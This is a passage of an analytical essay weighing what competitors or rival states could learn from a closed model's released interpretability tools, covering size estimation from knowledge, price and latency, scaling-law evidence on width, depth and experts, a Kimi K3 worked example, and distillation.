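Closed-model developers publish very little about their models' architecture. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety, and Anthropic did much the same for Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, but did not give their dimensions or the number of experts.

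Regulators can get more information than the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a form in which developers record a general description of the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the computation used to train it, among other things. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this information, and companies that build products on the model receive part of it. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code.

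DeepSeek (2026) published technical documentation for V4 that appears to follow the Code's form, with entries for the model's dependencies and architecture. This disclosed little extra, since DeepSeek also published the configuration file.

### What outsiders can estimate

In 2024, researchers recovered the widths of some commercial models through their public interfaces. OpenAI and Google then changed those interfaces, so the same attack is unlikely to work today.

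Outsiders can still estimate a model's total size from how many facts it can recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI fitted the relationship between recall and size on 89 open-weight models, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. Thompson reports in a survey of such methods that the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

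longform.social summarizes the other estimates, which include 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5. These are really estimates of how much a model knows. A developer who trained a model on more obscure facts could make it look larger than it is.

A model's size can also be estimated from its price and speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic served at around 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Epoch AI reasoned that a model as large as the original GPT-4 might only break even at that speed and price, and that Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably smaller. This method depends on guesses about a company's profit margin and how efficiently it runs its models.

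Estimates of training compute are even less direct. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative. It reasons mainly from estimates for other closed models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so errors in those estimates could carry over to this one.

Response times can also provide evidence about a model's attention mechanism, which a residual stream SAE can't. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page summarizes September 2026 measurements of how the time models take to start answering changes with prompt length. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the time grew with the square of the prompt's length, as expected with full attention. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost linearly. The Claude models might use linear or sparse attention in most layers, as many open models do, though differences in how the companies run their models could also contribute.

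The knowledge-based method is about as accurate as estimating size from an exact width. When Li tested it on open models left out of the fit, 68.5% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the real size and 87.6% were within a factor of three. In the guessing test with exact widths, seven of the nine estimates of total size were within a factor of two, and all nine were within a factor of three. Li's test was probably harder, because it covered many more models.

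If GPT-5.5 is as large as Li estimates, the engineer's guess about width would also have to change. Extending the trend among the nine open models to between 3.2 and 28.7 trillion parameters gives a width of roughly 9,000 to 16,000. This leaves the width fairly uncertain, and an exact figure would remove that uncertainty. Converting that figure into a parameter count would be riskier, though, because none of the nine models is wider than 8,192.

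## What a competitor would gain from the numbers

A rival could use a better guess at a closed model's size to estimate the developer's costs or to copy the design. The leading American developers keep these numbers private, so they evidently see some risk in disclosing them.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. It planned to give more details to third parties who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3 came with a long research paper, while the models since GPT-4 have only a mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages.

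Secrecy can leave outsiders with very poor estimates. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that GPT-4 had around 17 trillion parameters, by assuming it followed the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. A dense model of that size with GPT-3's proportions would have a width of about 57,000. If OpenAI had then released an autoencoder showing that GPT-4's width was 12,288, the same as GPT-3's, outsiders could have ruled out a dense model of that size immediately, because one that narrow would need more than 9,000 layers to reach 17 trillion parameters.

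A model's size also helps a rival estimate what it costs to train and run. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. By assuming a price for computing, a rival can convert these figures into costs and compare them with what the developer charges. If the rival knew the developer's profit margin, it could work out how far the developer could cut its prices. Architecture can greatly affect these costs. DeepSeek R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that commentators attributed its low cost partly to its architecture.

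A closed model's dimensions could also save rivals some expensive experiments. Nobody can afford to train dozens of frontier models of different shapes, so developers test small models and extrapolate. The published extrapolations disagree about how a model's shape should change as it grows:

| Source | Evidence | Best depth, for 100 times the parameters | Best width, for 100 times the parameters |
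|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion* | 30 models, up to 7 billion parameters | 2.0 times as many layers | 7.1 times as wide |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) | Existing families, such as Pythia and GPT-3 | 4.6 times as many layers | 4.6 times as wide |
| Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | 152 shapes, up to 50 million parameters | 8.3 times as many layers | 3.5 times as wide |

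The multiples follow from the growth rates in each paper. A leading developer has probably run its own experiments at larger scales. Rivals who knew its model's width and depth would see which of these predictions it ended up closest to.

Outsiders also once had reason to choose the wrong number of experts. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefits of adding experts fell sharply beyond 256. Kimi K2 had 384 experts per layer in 2025, and Kimi K3 has 896. If a rival had learned in 2023 that a successful closed model used several hundred experts, it would have had good reason to retest the supposed limit.

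A competitor might gain more from learning about an unexpected structure than from any of these numbers, because it can't test an idea it hasn't thought of. The missing MLP block in the first layer of Anthropic's 18L model is a small example, and Kimi K3's attention residuals are a larger one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) explains that attention residuals let layers read the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score. If K3 were closed, a cross-layer transcoder for it could have ordinary matrices, but publishing code for tracing circuits through the model would disclose these extra connections, because the code would have to reproduce them.

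Developers withhold these numbers, but that is only weak evidence that the numbers are valuable. A developer loses almost nothing by leaving a number out of a paper, so it might do so even if the number had only a small chance of helping a rival.

### How much width and depth matter

Kaplan and colleagues provided the classic evidence in 2020 that a model's shape hardly affects its loss. They varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of non-embedding parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. Changing the number of attention heads or the hidden size of the MLP blocks also had little effect over a wide range.

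A few percent still matters, because doubling the number of parameters in the same experiments lowered the loss by about 5%. The 6-layer model that came within 3% of a 48-layer one would therefore have needed almost 50% more parameters to match it. But that model's width was over 700 times its number of layers, and developers rarely consider such extreme shapes. A rival therefore has less to gain from learning another developer's exact choice of shape than the 3% suggests.

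More recent work finds larger effects, again mostly for unusual shapes. Fahim and Karim compared two models with about 7 billion parameters and found that one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a 5% lower loss than one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816. The paper gives inconsistent parameter counts for these models, but under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a 7% difference in size would change the loss by only about half a percent. Fahim and Karim trained each model only once, so some of the gap could be chance.

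Their best models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters were 75, 61 and 128 times as wide as they were deep. The much deeper models that did worse were only 13 to 44 times as wide as they were deep. Alibaba's dense models in Qwen-Scope are in much the same range as the best models, at 73 to 128 times. A rival that copied the proportions of a public dense model would therefore have avoided the problem without knowing any closed model's dimensions.

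The best shape also depends on a developer's hardware and software. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, in 11 widths and 18 depths. Deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, the opposite of what Fahim and Karim found for very deep models. But they took much longer to train with typical open-source software, because the chips ran them less efficiently. A developer with better software might choose a deeper model than its rivals should. *Gemstones* also found that existing industry models mostly lie along a single line when plotted by width and depth, so a closed model's position on that line probably wouldn't surprise competitors.

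Public models also provide some evidence about the disagreement in the table. By the 12·L·d² rule, Llama 3.3 70B has about 46 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B. It is 4 times as wide and has 2.9 times as many layers. For that increase in parameters, Fahim and Karim's growth rates imply 1.8 times as many layers, and those of Sun and colleagues imply 5.8 times as many. The actual ratio lies between the two, and anyone can calculate it from the models' published dimensions.

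Width can have a larger effect on the cost of running a model. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width and the split of parameters between MLP and attention. Making a model too wide or too narrow raised its loss. With the same training budget, their best designs were up to 2.1% more accurate than Llama 3.2 and generated up to 42% more text per second.

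A 42% gain would be worth a lot to a company that serves millions of users, but it depends on the split between MLP and attention as well as the width, and an SAE on the residual stream discloses only the width. Bian and colleagues also published their method, so a rival can find a good design of its own by training a few small models.

### Larger effects in the parts an SAE doesn't show

A model's efficiency depends most on choices about its experts. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It matched a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute.

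Going from few experts to many has a smaller effect, but still a larger one than most changes in shape. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports small-scale experiments that varied the total number of experts while always running eight for each token. Models with 384 experts reached the same loss with 41% less compute than models with 64, and 13% less than models with 256.

| Design choice | Reported effect | Tool that would disclose it |
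|---|---|---|
| 32 layers instead of 64, dense 7B model | 5% lower loss | Residual stream SAEs for every layer |
| Better width and MLP-to-attention split, dense 3B model | Up to 42% more text per second | Any residual stream SAE for the width; an NLA or adapter for the split |
| Twice as many attention heads | 0.5% to 1.2% lower loss; 83% more compute for Kimi K2 to process 128,000 tokens | Attention SAE, if the head size is known |
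| 384 experts instead of 64, with 8 active | 41% less training compute | Router probe, or a separate tool for each expert |
| MoE instead of dense | Over 85% less training compute | Router probe, or a separate tool for each expert |

The experiments used different models and measures, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the two largest savings in training compute come from choices that a residual stream SAE can't disclose.

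A competitor that learned the expert count of a closed mixture-of-experts model in 2026 would mostly be confirming a number it could already calculate from published research. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that activating a smaller share of the experts lowers the achievable loss at every compute budget tested, and gives a formula for the effect. Tencent's *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives formulas for the best number of active experts, proportion of shared experts and ratio of active to total parameters.

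### Data, training and infrastructure

Some models have the same width and depth but very different abilities. GLM-5.3, for example, sometimes succeeded in Anthropic's tests of exploiting software flaws, while GLM-5.2 never did. SAEs for the two models would have the same shapes, so a competitor could not learn from those shapes what explains the improvement.

Changing only the training data can measurably affect a model's performance. The Kimi K2 team rewrote its training texts in different styles and tested the effect on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. An early version of the model scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original texts and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. The architecture and total number of passes were the same.

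Training methods matter too, because a large run can fail. In a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, the Kimi K2 team found that some attention scores rose above 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. They fixed this by shrinking the query and key weights of the affected heads whenever the scores passed a limit, then trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. A rival with the same architecture but no such fix might have lost weeks of work on thousands of chips. Matrix sizes would not reveal the fix, because it changes only the values of the weights.

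Developers' behavior also suggests that data and methods are worth more than dimensions. Makers of open-weight models release every dimension along with the weights, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that they rarely release their data, intermediate versions or the reasons for their decisions.

*K2-Horizon* presents six models with all of this included. Its MoE model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters came within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark. The two have very different architectures but were trained on the same data. The largest of the six has 375 billion parameters, fewer than most of the four open-weight models it was compared with, yet it ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks.

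It is hard to say exactly how much of a lead comes from each source. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, but this figure combines the effects of new kinds of attention, attention residuals, a new expert design, better data and better training. Even if architectural changes account for most of the gain, a set of residual stream SAEs would show only that the model had become deeper.

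### A worked example

If Kimi K3 had been a closed model, a competitor who found a set of residual stream SAEs for it would have learned that the model has 93 layers and a width of 7,168. Kimi K3 is a useful example because it was close to the frontier when it came out in July 2026, and its real dimensions are public, so they can be used to check what the competitor infers.

The estimate of K3's size in the table comes from the same method as the guessing test with nine open models, and is based only on the other eight. The costs are for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 20% efficiency and rents for $2 an hour.

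| | Knowing only that it is a large MoE | Knowing the width and depth | Real size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 72 billion | 104 billion |
| Total parameters | 0.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Operations per output token | 60 billion | 145 billion | 208 billion |
| Computing cost per million output tokens | $0.17 | $0.40 | $0.58 |

Knowing the two dimensions raises the estimate of active parameters from less than a third of the true number to about 70% of it. A real competitor would gain less, because it could already estimate the size from the model's price, speed and factual knowledge.

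The better estimate would barely help a competitor estimate Moonshot AI's profit margin. The company charges $15 per million output tokens, so the computing cost is between 1% and 4% of the price in every column. The cost depends more on the assumed efficiency. With 72 billion active parameters, it is $1.61 at 5% efficiency and $0.20 at 40%, a wider range than the table's. The calculation also leaves out research, staff, idle chips and the extra computation that attention requires on long texts. The competitor would learn more about the margin from someone who knew how Moonshot AI runs its servers.

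The amount of training compute also remains uncertain. At 72 billion active parameters, each trillion training tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, but the competitor can't tell from the SAEs how many tokens the developer used. If it could narrow the number only to between 15 and 45 trillion, its estimate of the training compute would span a factor of three.

The competitor might try to fill in the missing details from published research. Tian and colleagues found that experts work best when their hidden size is between a sixth and a quarter of the model's width. For K3 this would be about 1,200 to 1,800, but the real value is 3,072. Applying the published rule to K3's exact width would therefore give an estimate that looked precise but was too low by a factor of about two.

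Finally, the numbers might influence the competitor's own next model. K3's width is 77 times its number of layers, almost the same ratio as in GLM-5.2, so the competitor would get no new idea from the ratio itself. It would learn most by comparing K3 with Kimi K2, which has the same width but only 61 layers. The comparison would show that Moonshot AI had made its model deeper instead of wider, and the competitor might test a deeper design of its own.

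The layer count could also mislead a competitor. Moonshot AI says attention residuals help information flow through the model's layers, so they may be the reason 93 layers worked well. A competitor that copied the depth without the residuals might get a slower model with little benefit.

A competitor who knew the exact width and depth of a mixture-of-experts model still couldn't work out its total parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, but their total parameter counts are 671 billion, 1.04 trillion and 1.6 trillion. The 12·L·d² rule, where L is the number of layers and d is the width, gives 37.6 billion active parameters for all three, while the actual counts are 37, 32.6 and 49 billion.

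Developers can also build on such designs openly, without a closed model's dimensions. The Kimi K2 team followed DeepSeek-V3's architecture and changed mainly the numbers of experts and attention heads. A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, also has 61 layers and the same type of attention. Its developers built it in about four months with government support, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

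### Rival states

Governments may worry about sharing safety research with a rival country, even when the companies involved have little to lose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) covers four areas: verifying claims about AI systems, agreeing on protocols, sharing infrastructure, and evaluating models. For each, it assesses whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

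They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, with minimal risk of advancing anyone's capabilities. Evaluations carry more risk because techniques for getting a model to perform at its best in a test can also make it more useful, and tests involving weapons or cyberattacks may require secret knowledge. Sharing infrastructure could expose details of a country's existing systems.

Bucknall and colleagues don't assess interpretability, but they say their list of areas is incomplete, and their questions can be applied to a released SAE. By "other sensitive information" they mainly mean secrets about technologies besides AI, such as weapons or power grids. A model's width isn't such a secret, so the relevant question is whether knowing it would help a rival catch up. It would probably help China very little, because Chinese companies already publish the dimensions of models only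 months behind the frontier.

Interpretability methods could help a competitor more than a model's dimensions do. For example, the maker of the SAEs for Qwen3.8-27B built them to help speed up the model. A government concerned about such uses would have to restrict papers and code, because removing the dimensions from a release wouldn't affect those uses.

Bucknall and colleagues also describe two precedents for limited sharing. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Later, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rival states could similarly agree in advance which layers of a model to share tools for and which labels to remove.

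If two countries agreed to limit training compute, disclosing a model's size would be the purpose of their cooperation. Inspectors could multiply the model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six, and compare the result with the declared figure. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for confirming training compute probably wouldn't advance capabilities. An SAE would be a poor substitute for such a method, because it gives only a rough idea of the number of active parameters and doesn't show the number of training tokens.

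### Compared with distillation

Distillation gives a rival much more than architectural numbers do. The rival sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It doesn't need to know the stronger model's width or depth, and its own model can have a completely different shape.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Those three companies publish the dimensions of their own leading models. The agencies accused them of taking outputs, which a competitor can use to train its own model in some of the skills that an American developer paid to train.

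In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* by Reuters (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

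Distillation helps rivals catch up in a way that knowing a model's width or layer count can't. A competitor can use millions of Claude's answers to train its own model to write code, but knowing Claude's width gives it no training examples. Among interpretability tools, only a natural language autoencoder for a closed model would offer comparable help, because it contains a lightly retrained copy of that model.
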